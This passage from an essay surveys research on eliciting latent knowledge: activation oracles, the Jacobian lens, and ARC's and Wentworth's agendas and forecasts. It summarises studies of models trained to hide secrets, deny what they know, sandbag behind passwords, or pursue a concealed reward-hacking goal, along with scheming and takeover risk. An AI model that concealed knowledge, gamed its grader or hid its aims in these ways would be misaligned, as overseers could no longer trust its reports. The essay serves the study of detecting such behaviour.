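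These results support ARC's hope that developers can train honest reporters without first defining truth or knowledge. They also support its interest in unusual internal mechanisms, although the detector used ordinary statistics rather than the explanations that ARC has tried to define. But the test was easier than ARC's worst case. The researchers had trained the models to give Alice's correct answers, which may have made the truth easier to find than something a model had learned by itself. Bob's mistakes also follow short rules, whereas a human simulator would make the mistakes of a whole human model of the world.

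### Asking one model about another's activations

ARC wanted a reporter that could answer many questions in ordinary language. Activation oracles come closer to this than probes, which each answer only one question. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about the activations of another model, the target. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made each oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the target.

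The question contains placeholders, and the researchers add the target's activations to the oracle's own activations at those positions:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, and v is the activation taken from the target. The formula rescales v to the same length as h before adding it, so activations from different sources have a similar effect.

Each oracle learned from about a million examples of three kinds. In some, it answered questions about the instructions given to the target. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review was positive or a statement was true. In the rest, it used the activations to predict nearby words in the original text. The last task avoids ARC's problem with mistaken labels, because the right answers come from the text. But it rewards the oracle for reporting what the text contained, not facts about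 the world that people can't check.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that hide information. Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, had created three families of these:

- **A secret word.** Each of 20 models gives hints about a word but never states it.
- **The user's gender.** The models act on this information but deny having it.
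- **A coded instruction.** The model decodes an instruction in its prompt and follows it without revealing it.

The oracles had not been trained on activations from these models. They found the secret word in 21% of tests, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. For the coded instruction, they scored 59%, compared with 52%. An oracle can therefore recover information that appears neither in the prompt nor in the model's answer. Training on more varied tasks generally improved the results, an encouraging sign that a reporter might generalise beyond its training questions.

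At 21% accuracy, the oracle was still wrong about the secret word almost four times out of five. On one of the three families, it also did worse than a method that doesn't look inside the model and only has it complete a message that begins "The secret is". The researchers wrote two questions for each test and used the one that worked better on separate validation examples, which they could do only because they knew the secrets.

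Later work found other weaknesses. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes safety tests by another team in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. That team attributed this partly to the oracles' lack of training in how confident to be. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, which they may fail to put into words even when the activations contain them.

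An oracle could also give a specific answer that is wrong. It is a full language model, so it could work out from the activations what the footage looks like and then answer as a human viewer would, which would make it a human simulator. The experiments don't show whether oracles do this for events that mislead people, because the secrets in these tests were words and instructions.

Other researchers have tried to recover hidden abilities in password-locked models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that one team recovered almost all of the hidden performance by training on examples from a weaker model and then using the weaker model to judge the answers. This result is consistent with ARC's hope that a weaker overseer can train a stronger system. But the paper also cites a finding that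 fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data can erase most of the behaviors that researchers implant in test models. Undoing implanted concealment may therefore be easier than undoing concealment that a model learned by itself.

### Finding words inside a model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) is the study that comes closest to reading a model's concepts directly. Gurnee and colleagues searched several Claude models from the AI company Anthropic, mainly Sonnet 4.5, for internal variables that correspond to words the model could say.

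Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, where the model selects its next word. For each layer ℓ, they calculated an average effect over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

This average includes effects on later words as well as the next one. Combining it with the table the model uses to turn activations into words gives each word a direction in the activations. For example, moving the activations in the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later.

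When Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6, so the "spider" direction was part of the computation and not just correlated with it. Across 50 questions that required a similar unstated step, swapping directions produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

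This is some of the best evidence for the optimistic view that models contain familiar concepts in a form people can find. Gurnee and colleagues didn't need a label for each concept or a mathematical definition of abstraction, so the result also fits ARC's view that researchers can make progress before anyone has defined a concept.

For a typical concept, the directions that the lens identifies account for only 6–7% of the variation in the model's representation of it, but they have the most effect on the model's answers. Swapping the part of the representation along these directions put the intended word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. The rest may still affect what the model does.

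Gurnee's team demonstrated this by swapping the model's direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" and giving it several tasks on Spanish passages.

| Task | Before the exchange | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Writes Spanish | Writes Spanish |
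| Say whether a version with an added French sentence switches language | Yes | Yes |

After the exchange, the model reported that the passage was French but continued it in Spanish. The same pattern appeared across eight passages. In another test, a model had to start a new line at the right width, which requires some record of how many characters the line contains. The lens showed no number while the model did this, but a number appeared when the researchers asked the model for the count.

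An ELK reporter that reads only the variables behind a model's statements could miss the variables behind its forecasts. In the vault example, the variables behind the statements might encode "safe" while those behind the forecasts track a theft. The results show that both kinds of variable can exist in one model and disagree, but not how often this happens naturally, because the experimenters had to create the conflict artificially.

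The lens also revealed some information that models had not stated. Researchers had trained one model to exploit supposed biases in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal that goal. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" even when this model answered unrelated questions, such as simple arithmetic, but not when it was applied to a comparison model without the hidden goal. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, the model read invented search results and ignored them in its reply, while the lens showed "fake" and "fraud".

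An auditor could find these words without knowing the secret in advance, unlike with a probe for one chosen concept. But someone still has to decide that "reward" points to a hidden goal. The lens lists words without showing how they are related, so an auditor who saw "diamond", "screen" and "fake" could not tell which object was fake. It also works mainly for concepts that have a single word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring these variables is enough to catch every dangerous plan, since a well-practised behavior might bypass them.

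The lens is also a poor test of whether minds converge. It searches for variables that match human words, so it can't reveal how much of a model's computation has no human equivalent. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that word-like variables may be prominent because language models receive mostly text and produce text. They predict that models able to generate images might develop a visual counterpart. If that explanation is right, the SmartVault's predictor, which receives and produces footage, might have far fewer variables that anyone could name.

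### Why ARC's worst case remains untested

All these experiments need questions with known answers. Mallen and colleagues explain that they couldn't have measured success on questions that defeat human experts. They instead used questions that were hard for the models, or hard by some simple measure such as the size of the numbers, and imagined an overseer who could label only the easy ones.

Good results under these conditions support only limited conclusions. If a reporter answers 1,000 randomly chosen test questions without a mistake, its error rate on questions of that kind is probably below 0.3%. That bound doesn't cover other kinds of questions, such as whether a plan will fool every camera. The theorem from Friedl and colleagues implies that even perfect results on the questions people can check don't guarantee honesty on other questions.

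The models' concepts are also close to ours. The test questions were about capitals, sums, secret words and the language of a passage, and the models had learned from text in which people discuss such things. ARC's hardest cases involve predictors whose concepts have no short translation into human ones. A linear probe succeeds only when the translation is short, so the probes' successes suggest that today's language models are not such predictors, at least for these questions. Those successes don't show how a probe would perform on a predictor that is.

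An artificial world could separate these two limitations. Researchers could, for example, train a predictor on the Game of Life and test it on questions about the large moving objects that people see on the grid. They could find every right answer by running the rules, and the predictor would have learned nothing from human language. If a simple probe still found those objects, even in patterns unlike any in its training, that would be better evidence for natural abstractions than another comparison between language models. If every accurate translation became longer as the grid grew, that would be evidence that ARC's counterexample can occur in a real network.

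Even then, the experiment would lack the SmartVault's planner, which searches for plans that produce footage of a safe diamond. Mallen and colleagues tested their probes on mistakes by Bob that were fixed in advance, and Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on secrets that other people had chosen. Neither team let a planner search through millions of plans for the ones where the reporter was wrong.

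## Where did each side expect progress, and what came of it?

ARC and Wentworth both expected theory to come first, and both forecast how quickly it would advance. Other researchers ran most of the experiments on trained models.

ARC planned to play many quick rounds of the builder-breaker game on paper and use the counterexamples to find better training strategies. Wentworth planned to prove theorems about abstraction, checking his mathematics against ordinary physical systems along the way, and then turn the theorems into tools for reading trained models. He explained in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) that he thinks trial and error works well mostly in fields where a solid theory has already narrowed down what to try.

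### The early forecasts

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | ARC | Significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear sense of why ELK is hard | Partly met |
| December 2021 | Christiano | Perhaps a 25% chance of major progress within a year | Untestable on its own |
| December 2021 | Christiano | Perhaps a 50% chance that worst-case ELK is solvable | Untestable so far |
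| February 2022 | Wentworth | A way to separate one abstraction from another within a few months | Missed |

Christiano and colleagues had no solution by the end of 2022, but they understood the difficulty better. In 2021 they couldn't tell whether they faced one fundamental obstacle or a series of technical ones. A year later Christiano could describe a specific obstacle: two very different mechanisms might produce the same prediction and be practically impossible to tell apart. Nobody had shown that ELK must run into this obstacle, however. The group's forecast of progress was also easy to meet, because it counted progress in either direction.

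Christiano's 25% estimate is harder to judge. If "major progress" means something close to a solution, it didn't happen, but he had given a 75% chance that it wouldn't, and one outcome is little evidence of whether 25% was the right number. The outcome he gave 50% would require a worst-case solution or a proof that none exists. The theorem from Friedl and colleagues isn't such a proof, because it covers only training methods that give developers no reason to expect the honest reporter over the dishonest one.

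Wentworth's forecast failed more clearly. He had expected to work out how to separate abstractions within months, and had planned to extend the resampling method. Almost four years later, he wrote that natural latents could separate abstractions "to some extent". For example, one can separate a summary of an electronic circuit into wires and transistors by looking for parts of the summary that are natural latents over different pieces of the circuit. This partial answer didn't come from the resampling method.

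### Wentworth's yearly plans

Wentworth has published an account of his plan around the end of most years since 2021. In December 2022 he reported that theory had advanced considerably faster than he expected, while applying it had gone slightly slower. He noted that this pattern can be a sign that a theory is becoming detached from reality, but said the gap was too small to worry him much.

*The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) sets out the sequence Wentworth had in mind. Researchers would first resolve their confusions about agency and abstraction well enough to make interpretability reliable. They would then look through an AI's concepts for a suitable goal and redirect the AI's own search process towards it. ELK needs only the concept-reading part of this plan. Wentworth sees this as one possible plan among many, and works on natural abstraction because he thinks most plans that could succeed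 will get stuck without it.

He and Lorell came closest to testing the theory on ELK's central task when they tried to build an image editor. They spent three or four months in late 2023 and early 2024 trying to find natural latents inside an image-generating network. If these matched human concepts, a user could change one to move a single person's head without altering the rest of the picture. The editor did not work very well.

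Wentworth told a commenter that the editor had done about as well as his earlier experiment on a small network trained on handwritten digits, which he had counted as a success. But in that experiment he had only wanted to move something in a natural way, whereas the editor had to move a particular thing, which takes a precision that the SmartVault's owner also needs.

The result is weak evidence against the theory, because Wentworth and Lorell deliberately tried the easiest and crudest method at each step. They later considered the project a major mistake, mainly because it taught them so little. Several weeks of applying natural latents to fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable.

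By the end of 2024, Wentworth had largely given up hope that alignment research would soon settle on a shared framework and speed up. He put the chance of a good outcome at "definitely below 50%" and assumed that he and Lorell would have to do more of the work themselves. They estimated that they needed to be three or four times as productive to be on track.

He also guessed that the excitement about OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models was overblown. If so, he thought dangerous AI was about ten years away and an AI winter, a sharp fall in interest and investment, was likely within about a year. Otherwise he expected dangerous AI in two or three years. No winter had come by October 2026, which by his reasoning should make the shorter estimate more likely. It should also make it more likely that researchers will need to hand much of the research to AI.

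### Pictures or text

Wentworth and Lorell chose image generators because they wanted to study patterns in the physical world. Text is already a high-level description of that world, so an interpretability researcher might learn how the words "human" and "dog" are related without learning much about humans and dogs. Wentworth called the field's focus on language models a mistake.

One commenter replied that the laws governing how networks learn are probably much the same for pictures and text. Another had heard that interpretability techniques often work better on larger language models. Gurnee and colleagues' later success with Claude gives the critics some support, but it doesn't address Wentworth's complaint, because their method looks for words.

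In 2025 natural latents stopped being Wentworth and Lorell's main focus. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth calls them a foothold and says he doesn't yet know what the next one will look like. Natural latents describe which information matters, but reveal much less about how to represent it or what laws connect the variables. Someone who used them to find the diamond's position would still need another method to work out how it moves.

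Wentworth and Lorell now also approach the problem by looking inside trained networks. Researchers could train several kinds of network on images or video and look for common rules about how they store patterns in the world. Ideally, researchers wouldn't need to know beforehand which patterns to look for. Wentworth describes this area as wide open.

He expects to need something like singular learning theory, a mathematical account of which solutions a network is likely to learn. A commenter objected that its basic version describes a learner that considers every possible network at once, while real training moves in small steps. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all of them are in place. The commenter roughly estimated that training would need a number of steps proportional to

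e^(1000c)

where c is a constant that depends on the training method. If the network could learn the same solution in useful chunks of at most 50 parts, the exponent would fall to 50c. The commenter had not worked this out rigorously. But if it is right, a predictor might acquire a variable for the diamond only if half-finished versions of that variable already improve its forecasts. A concept could then suit the world very well and still be missing from the network.

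One commenter thought Wentworth had jumped from a few examples to a general theory, and doubted that natural latents were much progress towards understanding human concepts. Another compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for one for a strong economy. Neither had a better method for finding a diamond in a predictor, but the image editor's failure lends some support to their doubts.

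### ARC turns to rare failures

ARC consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu when it held its ELK contest, according to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*. By 2025 its researchers had moved from proposing reporters to formalising explanations, and then to a goal that was easier to measure and test. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor thought ELK made philosophical sense but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models.

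The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted to estimate how a network behaves more accurately than by running it on random inputs. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a researcher who first interned there in 2022 wrote that ARC had made faster conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 than in any year since that internship. The work rests on the matching sampling principle, which is roughly the belief that a method that analyses a network's structure can always do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation.

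To see why this would matter, suppose a planner hides a theft in one situation in a million. If p is that probability and n is the number of random tests, the typical error of an estimate from sampling is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If the planner hides a theft with a probability of one in a million, an estimate from 10,000 tests has a standard error of about one in 100,000, ten times the probability being estimated. There is a 99% chance that no test would reveal a theft. But if somebody knew that the planner hides a theft only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of 1%, a few thousand tests would be enough to estimate each condition's probability fairly well. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.01³, or one in a million.

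*ARC's research agenda*, an outside critique, attributes the current plan to an account that Michael Winer published in June 2026. In that account, Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer describes how ARC hopes to align a powerful AI:

1. Monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it.
2. Use that structure to improve an estimator of the model's behavior.
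3. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs the model will face, and estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model to make that probability smaller.

Winer was giving his own view, not the organisation's, but Christiano's plan is similar. Christiano announced in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he was executive director again. He wants to explain why a model does well in training, use the explanation to predict how the model will behave elsewhere, and use those predictions to build a better loss function.

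ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard. Christiano said that success on AlgZoo, a set of very small networks, would be a huge milestone. One of these networks has only 432 parameters. Critics also doubt that the method would detect everything dangerous. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* gives the example of a model that schemes, hiding its real aims until it can act on them. The computation behind the scheming may contribute nothing to the model's performance in training, so the search for explanations must somehow cover it without wasting effort on every other detail that doesn't affect performance. Someone who had returned to ARC, apparently Christiano, claimed in reply that the answers were much clearer in 2026 than in 2025.

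### What an explanation would leave out

A commenter asked Christiano what ARC's kind of explanation would reveal about a chess program. Christiano answered that it should predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. If the program sometimes played badly on purpose, the predicted chance of winning would fall in those games. But the explanation wouldn't include the fact that the bad play was deliberate, and no one could use it to teach another person the rules of chess.

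ARC would accept an explanation that no human could read, as long as it gave accurate estimates. But someone still has to specify which event it should estimate.

Christiano suggested estimating the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. For the SmartVault, this would reveal a fake diamond that an inspector could detect, but not a theft arranged so well that every later inspection also found a diamond. He proposed imagining a larger investigation with all AI systems shut down, and thought reliable answers to such questions would provide most of what ARC wants. He conceded that this was "far from bulletproof". At some point, researchers would have to define the causes of their observations, not only the observations.

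The SmartVault was meant to illustrate this problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still presents its current work as its best approach to the agenda in its ELK report. But Christiano says ARC hasn't recently spent much time on how to refer to those causes, because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all. ARC has postponed the part of ELK that is most like Wentworth's search for a pointer to the diamond.

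### Wentworth's account of the disagreement

In 2024 Wentworth tried to trace two of his disagreements to one belief each. He compared two people's views to copies of a program that differ in a single setting, which could change results throughout the program.

Wentworth thought the natural abstraction hypothesis was the difference between his view and that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI co-founder known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. If the hypothesis fails badly enough, an AI might have no concept that matches "human". Even if its goal were to keep humans around, it might replace them with something that people wouldn't consider human. Wentworth gave Yudkowsky's view about a 10–20% chance of being right.

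Yudkowsky's own description was less stark. He expected an AI to share some human concepts for predicting the natural world, such as electrons, but fewer concepts about action. He expected the largest differences in concepts that depend on a mind's own workings, such as "easy to understand". He also guessed that he and Wentworth disagreed more about whether machine learning could reliably give an AI any chosen goal. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed about this, because he didn't expect ordinary training to do so either.

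Their exchange is more encouraging for narrow elicitation than for the larger task of specifying human values. A diamond's location is a fact about the natural world, where even Yudkowsky expects some overlap between human and AI concepts.

An AI whose concepts overlap with human ones would not necessarily use them when it answers people. Wentworth, arguing a position he didn't fully hold, imagined an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. It could pass an exam by predicting which marks a physical system called "the grader" would make on the paper, without reasoning about what the questions mean. Such an AI would be a human simulator, and the examiner couldn't tell from its perfect score whether it shared the examiner's concepts.

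Wentworth traced his disagreement with Christiano to how easy it is to verify a solution. He thought people fail to notice important defects in most things they buy. For example, a badly placed screen can give someone a sore neck for years before they realise why. He expected the same problem when people ask AI systems to do alignment research, because the people won't know which flaws to look for. He thought the opposite view, which he attributed to Christiano, was almost certainly wrong.

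Several commenters thought Wentworth had misstated Christiano's view. One called the description inaccurate but didn't expect to explain the disagreement productively. Another pointed out that Christiano had claimed that checking a solution is easier than producing one, which can be true even when checking is very hard. Finding a hidden flaw in a refrigerator may take weeks, but designing a better refrigerator would usually take longer. Someone else noted that Christiano had withdrawn from public discussion after he began working for the US government, so Wentworth was relying on old writings.

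ARC's work supports the commenters. Christiano and colleagues posed ELK because people can't always verify that a plan is safe by watching its results. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that even optimists expect monitoring to break down once people can't recognise malicious behavior when someone points it out. Wentworth may be right that Christiano is more hopeful about delegating research to AI, but the two agree on the problem that motivates ELK.

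### The forecasts still open

Both groups remain small. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in the online review of AI safety research, estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on ARC's theoretical agenda, and names Xu, Eric Neyman, Victor Lecomte and George Robinson among them. Christiano expects ARC to grow rapidly and is hiring someone to automate more of its research. Wentworth still works mainly with Lorell, and estimates that the partnership has roughly tripled his own productivity.

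Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding one for a trained network is not much harder than training the network. He supports the work anyway because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for instance from 20% to 19.6%.

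Wentworth and Lorell have set no date for their next foothold. The related *Research Agenda* on building readable world models gives an optimistic timeline of three to five years, and it depends partly on a problem that Wentworth and Lorell are trying to solve.

Christiano sees a significant probability that, if ARC's approach fails, the failure will become clear within 6 to 12 months, which means during 2027. He didn't specify what would count as failure, but the small networks are an obvious test. If ARC's methods still can't explain a network with 432 parameters by then, it will be hard to argue that they will soon work on a predictor with trillions.
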